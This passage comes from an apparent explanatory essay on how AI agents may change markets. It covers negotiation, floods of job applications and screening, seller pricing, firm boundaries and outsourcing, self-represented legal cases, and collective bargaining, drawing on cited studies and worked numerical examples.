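The average loss therefore stays below twice what a tough agent can grab. The same limit holds when deadlock is more likely, because people who understand the risk will send reasonable agents often enough to avoid most clashes. The loss can exceed this limit if people misjudge the risk and keep sending tough agents.

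Agents in Project Swap seem to have had little to gain from being ruthless. Half of the 201 participating employees had agents told to be ruthless, while the other half had agents that were also supposed to see that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus raised results six times as much. The difference in instructions may have mattered so little because people's tastes in books differ. A swap can please both sides, and an agent that meets a stubborn counterpart can try another agent.

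A custody battle and a dispute over a server that can run only one language are at the other extreme, because nearly everything is contested and neither side can switch to another partner. Loyal agents are most dangerous in such cases, so a person who has one should probably use it to prepare for the talks and let a human mediator run them.

Many disputes fall in between, and the people involved can limit how much their agents can fight over beforehand. Maya and Rosa could look at who put in the money and the hours, and agree that neither will get less than 45 units or more than 55. A tough agent could then take at most 5 extra units, and by the same arithmetic the sisters would lose fewer than 10 units on average, however ruthless their agents were.

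## What happens to a market when everyone has an agent?

Maya's and Rosa's agents could at worst ruin one deal. Thousands of agents can damage a whole market even when they aren't in conflict, because an agent that saves its user effort can create work for the strangers who have to deal with it.

### A hundred applicants and fifty jobs

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 50 employers each have one job to fill. An application takes half an hour to write, so each person sends five. Each employer gets 10 and spends ten minutes reading each one, or 100 minutes in total. Then each job seeker gets an agent that writes applications without taking any of their time, and every agent applies for every job. Each employer now has 100 applications, which take 1,000 minutes to read.

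| | Five applications each | Fifty applications each |
|---|---|---|
| Applications sent | 500 | 5,000 |
| Applicants' time | 250 hours | None |
| Time per employer | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Time for all employers | 83 hours | 833 hours |
| Everybody's time | 333 hours | 833 hours |

The applicants save 250 hours and the employers lose 750. There are still only 50 jobs, so 50 people still go without.

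No applicant can fix this by sending fewer applications. Suppose employers pick at random and everyone sends five applications. Each applicant then has about a 41% chance of at least one offer. If one applicant alone applies everywhere, her chance rises to 99%. If everyone applies everywhere, each applicant's chance falls to 39%, and someone who sends only five while the rest apply everywhere has a 5% chance.

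Some of the extra reading could be worthwhile, since an employer with 100 applicants might find a better one than an employer with 10. But the employer has to be able to tell who is better, and that is also harder when applying takes no effort.

### What the effort used to show

When people could manage only five applications, an employer who received one knew that the sender had picked that job over 45 others. The employer could also learn something from the letter itself, for a reason that the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. Suppose a person who suits a job can write a convincing letter in 20 minutes, while someone who doesn't needs two hours to look up what the job involves. If their time is worth $24 an hour, the letter costs the first person $8 and the second $48. If sending it is worth $20 to either of them, only the suitable person writes one. If an agent writes the letter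 for free, both people send one, so a letter no longer shows the employer that its sender suits the job.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how the value of written proposals changed after ChatGPT appeared on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short proposal. They took 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation above average, roughly the top sixth, helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. The average bidder took only about a minute and a half to read the advertisement and apply, yet better-fitted proposals predicted who would complete the job. After ChatGPT they no longer did, and employers gave them much less attention.

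The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after it, and an application's chance of winning fell by 55%. AI may not explain all of this change, since Galdin and Silbert found that each worker sent only 23% more applications, while the number of workers per job rose by 76%. Easier writing may have attracted some of the additional workers, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how many.

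Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by simulating the earlier market without any proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, because workers could compete only on price. The total gain fell by only 1%, partly because nobody spent time writing proposals and partly because the less able workers also had lower costs. So the main harm was that more able workers lost work to less able ones.

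Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a button that the same site introduced in April 2023, which used AI to write proposals for workers on its more expensive plans. Using it raised the chance of a reply from about 7% to 10.6%, though the estimate is imprecise and the effect of having the button faded after two months. Meanwhile, the link between a well-tailored proposal and a reply weakened by 51%, and its link with a job offer weakened by 79%. Employers gave a little more weight to reviews of past work, which are harder to fake and which newcomers don't have. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled. Most workers sent the AI's draft almost untouched, but those who spent longer editing it got more offers.

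### When writing help is useful

Help with writing doesn't always destroy information. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Some got software that mostly corrected spelling and grammar, with no generative AI. Employers hired them 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them afterwards. A résumé without mistakes makes it easier to see what a person can do. But the jobseekers without the software were competing in the same market, so part of the 8% may have come at their expense.

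The results were worse when AI wrote whole advertisements for employers. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large online labour market offered AI-written drafts to a random selection of new employers. According to an earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), 181,962 employers joined the experiment in June and July 2023, and those with the tool described the job in a sentence or two and got a full advertisement back. Three quarters accepted the offer. Employers with access to the tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing.

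Each of their advertisements was also 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which offset the 19% rise in advertisements and left the number of hires about the same. In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles explains that the tool attracted employers who only wanted to see who was available. It also made advertisements vaguer, asking for an experienced go-getter where an employer might have asked for four years of Python. Jobseekers could no longer take a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious. They sent 106,565 more applications to employers with the tool but got no more jobs, and Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

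The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model. A current model could probably fix the vagueness by asking the employer which programming languages the job needs, but it wouldn't make an employer with little intention of hiring more serious about it.

### Screening by machine

Job applications have outgrown hiring. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications made through Ashby, a company that sells recruiting software. Employers received 121 applications per hire at the start of 2021, 319 at the end of 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The share that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to about 4%. Employers were hiring eagerly in 2021, so some of the rise reflects a weaker job market. LinkedIn's chief executive said in September 2026 that jobseekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending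 out 30% more applications*), a much smaller increase than the rise in applications per hire in Ashby's data.

Employers have responded with AI of their own, though estimates of how many use it vary between surveys. CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) reports a survey of hiring managers in which 87% used it at some stage of hiring. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, a professional body for HR managers, found that 46% of organisations expected to use AI in any of their HR work. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a résumé company's poll of 1,000 American HR staff, in which 65% said that AI rejects applicants before a person sees them.

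A screening agent could easily handle the reading. If it reads an application for a cent, 100 of them cost the employer $1, far less than the value of the 100 minutes it used to spend on ten. Finding the right people is harder. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants suit the job. Before agents, when applicants chose where to apply, perhaps five of the ten letters came from suitable people. Now the agent has to pick ten from 100 letters that all sound suitable, and if it can't tell them apart, only two of its picks will be suitable on average. If it can check a licence or a sample of work, all ten could be suitable, and the employer would be better off than before anyone had an agent.

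So screening agents restore the balance only when they look at evidence that an applicant's agent can't easily produce. If they score letters, an applicant can have a similar model rewrite hers until it scores well. As more letters pass, each one is less likely to succeed, so she sends more. Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop" (Royle, 2026, *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*). Tools that apply for every job on his site cost about $20.

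Employers seem to have coped with the volume of applications, but they still have trouble judging applicants. Perry found that the average recruiter made 7.3 hires a quarter in early 2026, up from 4.5 in early 2023, and that the people they interviewed got offers more often than in 2021. But staff now spend 23 hours interviewing for each technical hire, up from 18, so some of the work has moved from reading applications to interviewing. In a survey cited in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026), only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. In another, reported in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026), 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI.

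Screening also puts some people off. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching.

The race may have slowed. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers 161.8 million American applications, shows that applications stayed flat from January to August 2026 while hires rose 28%, so applications per hire fell by about a fifth.

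### How sellers respond

Agents can make shopping fairer as well as faster. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to hurt firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers buy much bigger plans than they need. Those firms will look for other ways to keep their margins.

Sellers could respond to agents by obscuring their prices. Suppose one hotel charges $120 a night and another charges $95 plus a compulsory $40 fee that appears on the last page. A tired traveller books the second, but an agent adds the fee and books the first. The second hotel might then sell rooms only in a package with breakfast, parking and a spa visit, a combination no rival offers, so the agent has nothing to compare it with.

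Many economists predicted that easy online search would push every shop's price for the same product down to the same low level. Shahidi and colleagues write that this mostly didn't happen, perhaps because searching still took people's time, which becomes more valuable as they become more productive. An agent can search without taking much of a person's time, so that obstacle should shrink. But sellers also made prices harder to compare. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison showed in 2009 how online sellers of computer memory used a cheap, low-quality module to reach the top of a price-comparison site, then steered visitors towards a more expensive one.

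Better matching can also raise prices without any trickery. Suppose a bookshop has a second-hand history of a small village. Walk-in customers would pay at most $6, so the owner asks $5. Online, an agent finds the author's granddaughter overseas, who would pay $40, and the owner asks $30. The price is six times higher, but she gains $10 from a book she would otherwise never have found. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to strengthen this effect, because a buyer who has found exactly what she wants has less reason to look elsewhere.

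Agents that know their users well could also help sellers charge each person a different price. Suppose three people would pay $12, $9 and $6 for something that costs $5 to supply. A shop that must set a single price does best at $9. It sells two and makes $8, and the buyer willing to pay $12 gains $3. If the shop knows what each person would pay, it charges $12, $9 and $6, sells all three and makes $12. The total gain rises from $11 to $12, but the buyers' share falls from $3 to nothing. An agent can protect its user by not revealing the most she would pay, but then some of the extra sales won't happen.

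Experiments in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results on whether agents get buyers lower prices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues' strong agents settled about 6% below the list price, but other buyers' agents gave away their budgets or let a platform's badge sway them. In these simulations, sellers couldn't change their list prices. A real shop that expects every agent to get 6% off can raise a $100 price to $106.40. Shoppers with agents then pay about the original $100, and shoppers without them pay $6.40 more.

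Sellers are also starting to write for agents instead of people. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a product sold more after its description was rewritten, but only one seller was rewriting. If all eight products on the page had new descriptions, their shares would still add up to 100%, so the sellers as a group would have spent money without gaining any share, like the applicants with their letters. Rothschild describes a better possibility, in which advertising no longer works on agents and firms could instead spend the money on improving their products and proving their quality.

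### Putting a cost back

If free messages flood a market, its organiser can make senders spend money or time on them again. But the same requirement is harder on people who have less money or time.

**Fees** are the simplest method. If an employer's time is worth $30 an hour, spending ten minutes on an application costs $5, and a $5 fee would make the sender bear that cost. Five applications would cost $25 and fifty would cost $250, so few people would apply everywhere. Wiles suggests something similar for employers, a charge of ten cents or a dollar for using AI to write an advertisement. But $5 means little to a jobseeker with $20,000 in savings and a lot to one with $40, so a paid application is poor evidence of interest. It may only show that the sender has money. Screening agents also weaken the case for a high fee. If an agent can read an application for a cent, a one-cent fee covers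 the cost, but it is too small to show that the applicant is interested.

**Limited tokens** make the sender give up something other than money, and rich and poor get the same number. Greenhouse lets a jobseeker mark one application a month, across all the employers on its platform, as a dream job. Chait says that people have marked nearly half a million applications and that employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. People presumably mark jobs that suit them, which would explain part of the difference, but employers still learn something from the mark.

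That fairness disappears if the platform sells more tokens. Around the time Freelancer.com launched its writing tool, free members could place 6 bids a month, members paying $4.99 a month could place 50, and members paying $8.95 could place up to 100. Suppose each job attracts 63 bidders with equal chances and the employer always hires one of them. Someone who places 6 bids in a month has a 9% chance of winning at least one job, and someone who places 100 has an 80% chance.

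**Interviewing every applicant** would discourage mass applications because each interview takes time. Greenhouse has bought a company whose AI conducts interviews by voice, and Chait asks why anyone would apply for thousands of jobs if each one meant an interview. At 20 minutes each, five interviews take under two hours and fifty take nearly 17. This is hardest on people with two jobs or small children. In Greenhouse's data, 38% of American applicants had already abandoned a job application because of an AI interview. The method also stops working once an agent can do the interview for its user.

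**Pay-per-crawl** is Cloudflare's system for charging automated visitors to websites. Shahidi and colleagues compare it to a tax on pollution, since the visitor pays for the traffic it causes. If each page cost a tenth of a cent, the woman whose agent rereads 4,000 flat listings every morning would pay $4 a day, or $120 a month. Her agent could cut the bill by reading only the new listings, if the site lets it find them. Otherwise, better-off renters would be able to search more thoroughly than poorer ones.

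**Proof of personhood** shows that each account belongs to a different real person. One version scans people's irises. Proof of personhood doesn't itself limit how much anyone sends, but the other limits depend on it, because someone with ten accounts can name ten dream jobs a month instead of one. It might also have helped the real candidates whom recruiters mistook for AI. Requiring iris scans would shut out anyone who can't get to a scanner or won't share an image of their eyes, and they may often be the people who most need the work.

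Some transaction costs are useful, and a market that removes them has to find a substitute. The $10 of effort that kept the used book unsold gave the buyer no information and protected nobody, so an agent should get rid of it. The half-hour letter showed employers who was interested and made people think before taking up ten minutes of a stranger's time. But it was an inefficient way to do both, since the 100 applicants spent 250 hours on letters. With five tokens each, they could show employers which jobs they wanted most while their agents filled in the forms. The tokens wouldn't show who could do the job, so employers would still have to test people or look at their work.

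## Will firms shrink if agents make markets cheaper to use?

An employer facing a hundred equally polished applications can also outsource the work instead of hiring. By Coase's rule, it should do so whenever outsourcing costs less than doing the work in-house. Agents make the market cheaper to use, which should lead firms to outsource more, but they also make firms cheaper to run.

### The bakery's van

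Suppose a bakery delivers bread to shops every morning. Its own van and driver cost $100 a day, and the owner spends $15 worth of time planning the round and sorting out problems. A courier would charge $90, because it can carry other customers' goods on the way back, but finding couriers, agreeing terms and chasing late deliveries would cost the bakery another $30 a day. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision. The bakery "makes" its own deliveries because that costs $115 a day, while buying them would cost $120.

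| | Own van | Courier | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $100 + $15 = $115 | $90 + $30 = $120 | Own van |
| Agents halve the cost of using the market | $115 | $90 + $15 = $105 | Courier |
| Agents also cut internal coordination by 80% | $100 + $3 = $103 | $105 | Own van |
| Agents halve both costs | $100 + $7.50 = $107.50 | $105 | Courier |

The bakery's own van starts out $5 cheaper than a courier, so the bakery switches only if agents save it over $5 more on dealing with couriers than on running its own round. If both coordination costs fall by the same percentage, the courier becomes cheaper once that percentage passes a third, because coordination cost more with couriers to begin with. If both fell to nothing, the bakery would compare only $100 for its own van with $90 for the courier.

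A firm can shrink in two ways, and Coase's theory concerns only the first. If a bakery replaces its driver with a courier, it does less itself. If it replaces its bookkeeper with software that it runs, it has fewer employees but does as much as before. A fall in the average number of employees per firm could come from either.

### A machine built for one customer

The bakery can swap one courier for another, but some suppliers are hard to replace. Oliver Williamson, the American economist who did most to develop Coase's rule, identified three features of a deal that affect whether a firm should do the work itself. The most important is how much either side has to invest in assets that would be worth much less in any other deal. Uncertainty favours doing the work in-house, since an employer can change its instructions when circumstances change, while a customer has to renegotiate. Frequency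 does too, because a firm can spread the cost of its own staff and equipment over many uses.

Specialised assets create a problem called hold-up. Suppose a box maker could build a $60,000 machine that makes boxes only in the shape the bakery needs. The boxes would be worth $100,000 to the bakery, so the machine would create $40,000 of value. Once it exists, nobody else would pay more than $10,000 for it, so the bakery can demand a lower price. If the two split the $90,000 they gain by continuing to deal with each other, the box maker ends up with $55,000, which is less than it spent. The box maker expects this, so it doesn't build the machine.

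A contract could prevent this if it covered everything that might happen, but no contract does. In Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 account, owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. If the bakery buys the machine itself, nobody can use control of the machine to force it into worse terms. But the box maker's staff then have less reason to learn to use the machine well, because the bakery can take it elsewhere. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more.

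Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), point out that no contract can set out how long a truck should wait at a loading dock in every situation. A company that owns the truck can just tell the driver to wait, but a company that has hired a carrier must negotiate. To prepare, the company lines up other carriers and the carrier looks for other loads nearby, which costs money even if neither of them switches.

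Agents could do that search for almost nothing, which might ease hold-up as well as save effort. If the box maker's agent finds another bakery that would pay $30,000 for the machine, an equal split of the remaining $70,000 gives the box maker $65,000, and it builds the machine. Any offer above $20,000 from another bakery would be enough. Searching helps much less when the specialised asset is knowledge, such as knowing how one hospital keeps its records, because no second buyer exists.

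### Forecasts of smaller and larger firms

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect agents to break up large firms in some industries. Their argument starts with the work of connecting suppliers' systems. If 20 suppliers each need a direct link to every other, there are 190 links to maintain, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. If they all connect to one shared standard, there are only 20 links, and a 21st supplier adds one.

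The customer still has to check the work, and Klein and Wieczorek's case for small firms holds only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of suppliers on a job. That is plausible when the customer can test each piece separately and undo mistakes. The condition fails for something like a bank's ledger, where all the pieces have to agree and someone may have to check each piece against every other.

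Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also makes large firms easier to manage, but they think whether firms shrink depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to keep up with changes in tax rules. A specialist with 200 clients can spread that cost at $250 each, while a company with its own tax department pays all of it. They therefore expect firms in law, medicine and software to split up and firms in logistics and manufacturing to consolidate. The argument would weaken if general-purpose models could keep up with new rules on their own, since the specialist would then have little cost to spread.

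Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses using agents, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast. They offer a few early signs in its favour and leave a full test to later research.

Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that agents will make firms larger instead. Firm size has been limited partly because people can pass on only some of what they know and managers have to make sure that staff are working. Agents can share what they learn across the firm almost at once, and their designers can in principle leave out any wish to slack off. The firm that produces most also collects the most data for improving its agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which, as it becomes cheaper to keep unrelated skills in one organisation, the economy at a certain point shifts suddenly from many specialist firms to a few large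 firms that work across many industries.

Hadfield and Koh treat this as a question for economists to study, and note that large firms need not have the power to raise prices. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Babina and colleagues found in 2024 that the growth associated with AI investment was concentrated among larger firms. That finding doesn't settle whether firms will do more work themselves or buy more of it from outsiders, because a growing firm can do both.

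Both forecasts include very large companies. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few of them to run the shared layer that connects everyone else, with mid-sized firms squeezed between them and the tiny specialists. For a small supplier, depending on one such company could be as uncomfortable as having only one customer for a $60,000 machine.

### Who answers for the result

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, think both sides leave out a cost. Whoever has to answer for the work when it goes wrong needs evidence that it was done properly. They expect firms to outsource a task when checking the result is cheap and the supplier can take on the responsibility. When either condition fails, the firm that has to answer for the task keeps control of the records, the review and the final signature. One company might let anyone's agent buy its software for extracting figures from documents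 but keep audit sign-off in-house.

Once agents halve the bakery's market costs, using the courier costs $105 a day, compared with $115 for the van. But if shops blame the bakery for stale bread no matter who delivers it, the bakery may also have to check when the courier collected and delivered each tray. If checking costs $12 a day, the courier costs $117 in total and the bakery keeps the van.

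Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a problem that appears later, which they call rule debt. Suppose a manager tells an agent to approve any refund under $200, and nobody records the rule elsewhere, tests it or reviews it. A year later, the company can't explain why it paid a fraudulent claim. In *Going Headless?* (2026), they add that whoever supplies the agent that combines specialists' products can copy one of those products or stop choosing it, even when the technical standards are open to everyone.

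Their theory rests on worked cases from fields such as auditing and procurement, and no measurements support it yet. The law could strengthen the effect they describe. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. A large firm can absorb an occasional $50,000 mistake and a freelancer usually can't, so such a strict rule would favour large firms.

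### What earlier computers did to firms

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1980s. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) predicted a shift from firms to markets. They reasoned, as in the last row of the bakery's table, that computers would cut coordination costs for both, and that markets had more of those costs to cut. They expected exceptions for products that a supplier customises for one buyer or that are hard to describe.

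Their best example was air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of bookings doubled from 35% to 70%, as they took business from the airlines' own sales departments. Malone and colleagues also imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would pick a flight to suit one traveller's preferences on price, stops and window seats.

In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1991; journal version 1994) tested the prediction on industry-level data. In industries that invested more in computers, the average firm later became smaller, and the link was strongest after two to three years. That supports the prediction, but such data can't show whether firms were buying more from outside or just employing fewer people. Computers also helped some companies grow. Economists writing in ProMarket give the example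 of Walmart, which became a leading retailer with the help of better supply-chain systems.

The trucking study bears more directly on the make-or-buy decision, because a company with goods to move could send them in its own trucks or hire a carrier. Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of American trucks from 1987, 1992 and 1997, when fleets were installing two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders logged how the driver had driven. More advanced systems also showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them contact the driver at any time.

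Trip recorders led companies to ship more of their goods in their own trucks instead of hiring carriers. Where use of the recorders rose by an extra 20 percentage points, the share of trucks owned by the companies shipping the goods rose by about 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with the advanced systems on 20% of trucks lowered that share by 3 points, in favor of hired carriers.

This happened because some drivers also unload and sort the goods, and a driver who dawdles over the unloading can make up the time by speeding. Companies can detect this from a log of the driving, so they could give their own drivers these mixed jobs with less worry. The effect appeared for cargo such as packaged food, where a driver's help is useful, but not for raw materials and bulky goods. Location tracking and messaging made it easier to find loads for return trips, which benefited hired carriers more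 because they serve many customers.

Baker and Hubbard found that IT adoption led to both larger and smaller firms in trucking. The overall effect was modest. By their simpler estimate, on-board computers account for about 1 percentage point of the 2.9-point fall in companies' own share of trucks between 1992 and 1997. Another method gave a much larger effect, but with wide margins of error.

An AI agent can do both jobs. When it finds partners and rearranges schedules, it resembles the messaging system and should favour markets. When it watches how staff work, it resembles the trip recorder, which favoured firms because it made jobs with several parts easier to manage, and employers are good at managing such jobs. But monitoring can also favour markets. Photographs of a decorator's wall show the result the customer is paying for, so two strangers can manage with a smaller deposit.

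### Lawyers inside and outside the firm

Legal work is a good test of whether AI has started to move the boundary between firms and markets, because companies can employ their own lawyers or hire a law firm. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) begins with a make-or-buy calculation that depends on how often the company needs the work. Suppose a company pays $150,000 a year to keep a contracts lawyer, plus $100 for each contract she reviews, while a law firm charges $600 a contract. She saves the company $500 per contract, so employing her breaks even at 300 contracts a year. If AI cuts her yearly cost to $100,000, the break-even point falls to 200. If AI also lets the law firm charge only $350, it rises to 400.

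So far, companies haven't brought much more legal work in-house. Among American lawyers in private employment, the share working in-house rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, before generative AI, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries that took up AI faster didn't add in-house lawyers faster. However, these figures end in 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. They also count lawyers rather than the work they do, so they wouldn't show whether a legal department was doing twice the work with the same staff.

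Companies seem to have changed which law firms they use. In 2025 revenue at the 100 highest-earning American firms grew by 13%, but billed hours at the 50 of them in Thomson Reuters' sample grew by only 0.1%. Hours at midsize firms grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. The top firms charge over $1,000 an hour and others about $600, and clients have been moving routine work to the cheaper ones. This began before generative AI, so AI can't be the whole cause. But it shows that a better-informed buyer may switch suppliers and still buy as much as before.

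Individuals changed more than companies did. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions involved someone without a lawyer. That share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and estimated a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend.

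Their model explains why this need not mean less work for lawyers. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of cases, while people representing themselves win 30% and spend $3,500 worth of effort on the paperwork. Hiring a lawyer is worthwhile for claims above about $8,300, and nobody does better by representing themselves. If AI cuts the effort to $500, people represent themselves on claims between about $1,700 and $15,000. Without AI, those with claims below $8,300 would have given up, and the rest would have hired a lawyer.

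The court figures fit a mixture that leans towards new cases. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of cases with a self-represented party grew by 86%, and the number without one grew by 21%. Household spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend in 2025. Self-representation rose most in cases that require a long complaint, such as civil rights cases, where it went from 26% to 38% of plaintiffs, and barely changed in intellectual property cases.

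Nobody recorded which of these people used AI, so the link is an inference from the timing and the type of case. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though the court figures come from public records. They also mention evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, so easier filing may not have brought people better results.

### Workers with agents of their own

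Most research on firm boundaries concerns agents that firms run for themselves, such as coding agents. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) concludes that coding agents make it worthwhile for companies to write more of their own small tools and custom applications, though they still mostly buy regulated software and critical systems. A company that writes its own software this way depends on the coding agent's supplier, so it has partly replaced one supplier with another.

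Agents that act for individuals could affect firms differently, though Shahidi and colleagues write about these agents mainly from the consumer's side. A company already has buyers, lawyers and accountants and spreads their cost over many deals. Someone who sells her own work has to do all those jobs herself, so an agent could save her a larger share of her time.

Suppose a design studio charges clients $50 an hour for an illustrator's work and pays her $38, or $1,520 for a 40-hour week. On her own she could charge $50, but she would spend 12 of her 40 hours finding clients, agreeing terms and chasing invoices, and would earn $1,400 for the other 28. If a personal agent cuts the unpaid work to 4 hours, she can earn $1,800 and has a reason to leave.

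The studio has agents too. If they halve the $12 it keeps from each hour, and competition for staff passes the saving on to her, she earns $1,760. She would then gain $40 a week by leaving, before counting the loss of paid holidays and a steady income. As an independent she would also have to negotiate every job, often against a client's better agent. If that lowered her rate by only 3%, she would lose $54 a week and be better off at the studio.

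She would also need more clients. Everyone else's agent would be looking for them too, and each job may draw far more bidders than before, as on Freelancer.com.

Some very small companies have been highly successful. Klein and Wieczorek cite WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, and the image generator Midjourney, with an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 staff. But WhatsApp succeeded long before AI agents, and both companies sell one product to millions of people, while an illustrator's income depends on hours she can sell only once. A rise in the number of one-person companies would also be hard to interpret, because some people start them after losing a job and others after choosing to leave one.

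Agents that monitor work in detail could let firms employ people they would once have had to hire as independent contractors. In American trucking, many drivers used to own their trucks, which gave them a reason to look after the engine. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that fewer drivers owned their trucks once on-board computers could record how they drove, especially on long hauls and with specialised trailers. The computers let companies own the trucks and still get careful driving.

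Who owns the agent may matter too. After three years with the illustrator, an agent has learned her clients' tastes, her prices and her way of working. If the studio supplies the agent, Grossman and Hart's reasoning suggests that she has little reason to teach it much, because she would lose what it had learned when she left. If she brings her own, the studio has to worry that its clients' details will leave with her. Their contract should settle who keeps the agent's memory before either of them has spent much effort building it up.

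Independence should therefore spread first in work that a client can describe beforehand and easily check afterwards, such as illustration or translation. It suits a shop assistant less well. Her agent could negotiate a new contract every morning, so the shopkeeper wouldn't need to know in January what will need doing in June. But by December she may be the only person who knows where everything is in the stockroom, and her agent could ask for double pay on the last Saturday before Christmas. When the shop is quiet in January, the shopkeeper's agent could offer her half. Both of them might prefer a wage to avoid these swings in pay.

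## Can agents help large groups act together?

The shopkeeper and the assistant can settle her pay between themselves. Other agreements need consent or money from thousands of people, who often fail to reach one even when all of them would gain.

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act in their shared interest. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates the argument with the example of farmers who want a tariff on imported crops. Suppose 50,000 farmers would each gain $40 from the tariff, and the campaign for it costs $200,000. Split evenly, that is $4 each, a tenth of what each would gain. But any one farmer benefits from the tariff whether or not he pays, and his $4 won't decide whether it passes, so he keeps the money. If they all reason this way, there is no campaign. The political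 scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Olson allowed two exceptions. Small groups can act together because each member gets a large part of the benefit and notices when another stops contributing. Large groups can too if they have what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Doctors' associations offer members journals and insurance, and some unions make membership a condition of the job. The unemployed have nothing comparable, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them.

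Agents would remove one obstacle, the time it takes to join. If hearing about the campaign, judging it and signing up takes a farmer an hour worth $24, he may not bother even if he is happy to pay the $4. An agent could do all that for a few cents. It could also arrange selective incentives, such as cheaper fertiliser for members only. But without such incentives, a farmer who cares only about his own income still does better by keeping the $4, and an agent loyal to him would advise him to keep it.

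### A price for the whole neighbourhood

Krier expects agents to make possible the mass bargaining that Coase thought too expensive. In one of his cases, a developer wants to put an ugly building on a residential street, and the developer's agent looks for a price that every homeowner would accept. In another, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the extra pollution.

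If each resident would accept the smoke for $300, the coalition's price is $3 million. A factory that gains $4 million from expanding pays it, and one that gains $2 million doesn't expand. Both outcomes are efficient if the residents' agents report the right figures and the coalition doesn't lose a deal by demanding too much.

A homeowner whose consent a developer needs can demand far more than would compensate her for the building. Krier's main answer to such holdouts is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately tells the club's software the lowest payment she would accept, and the software uses these minimums to set one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount.

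As with a single owner and buyer, a homeowner in the club can still gain by overstating her minimum. Suppose ten homeowners face a developer who would pay a total of up to $100,000. Nine would accept $2,000 each, and the tenth needs $6,000. The lowest single price that everyone would accept is $6,000, or $60,000 in total. Because the tenth homeowner's figure sets that price, she can enter $9,000 and receive $3,000 more.

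Suppose a developer needs ten homeowners to agree to a project, and one of them needs $12,000 in compensation. Paying all ten that price would cost $120,000, so the developer gives up, although $30,000 would have compensated everyone. Paying each homeowner the amount she says she needs would save the project, but it would give all ten a reason to exaggerate. The developer could offer everyone $10,000 and ask for a yes or no. Nobody would gain by lying, but the homeowner who needs $12,000 would say no and stop the project.

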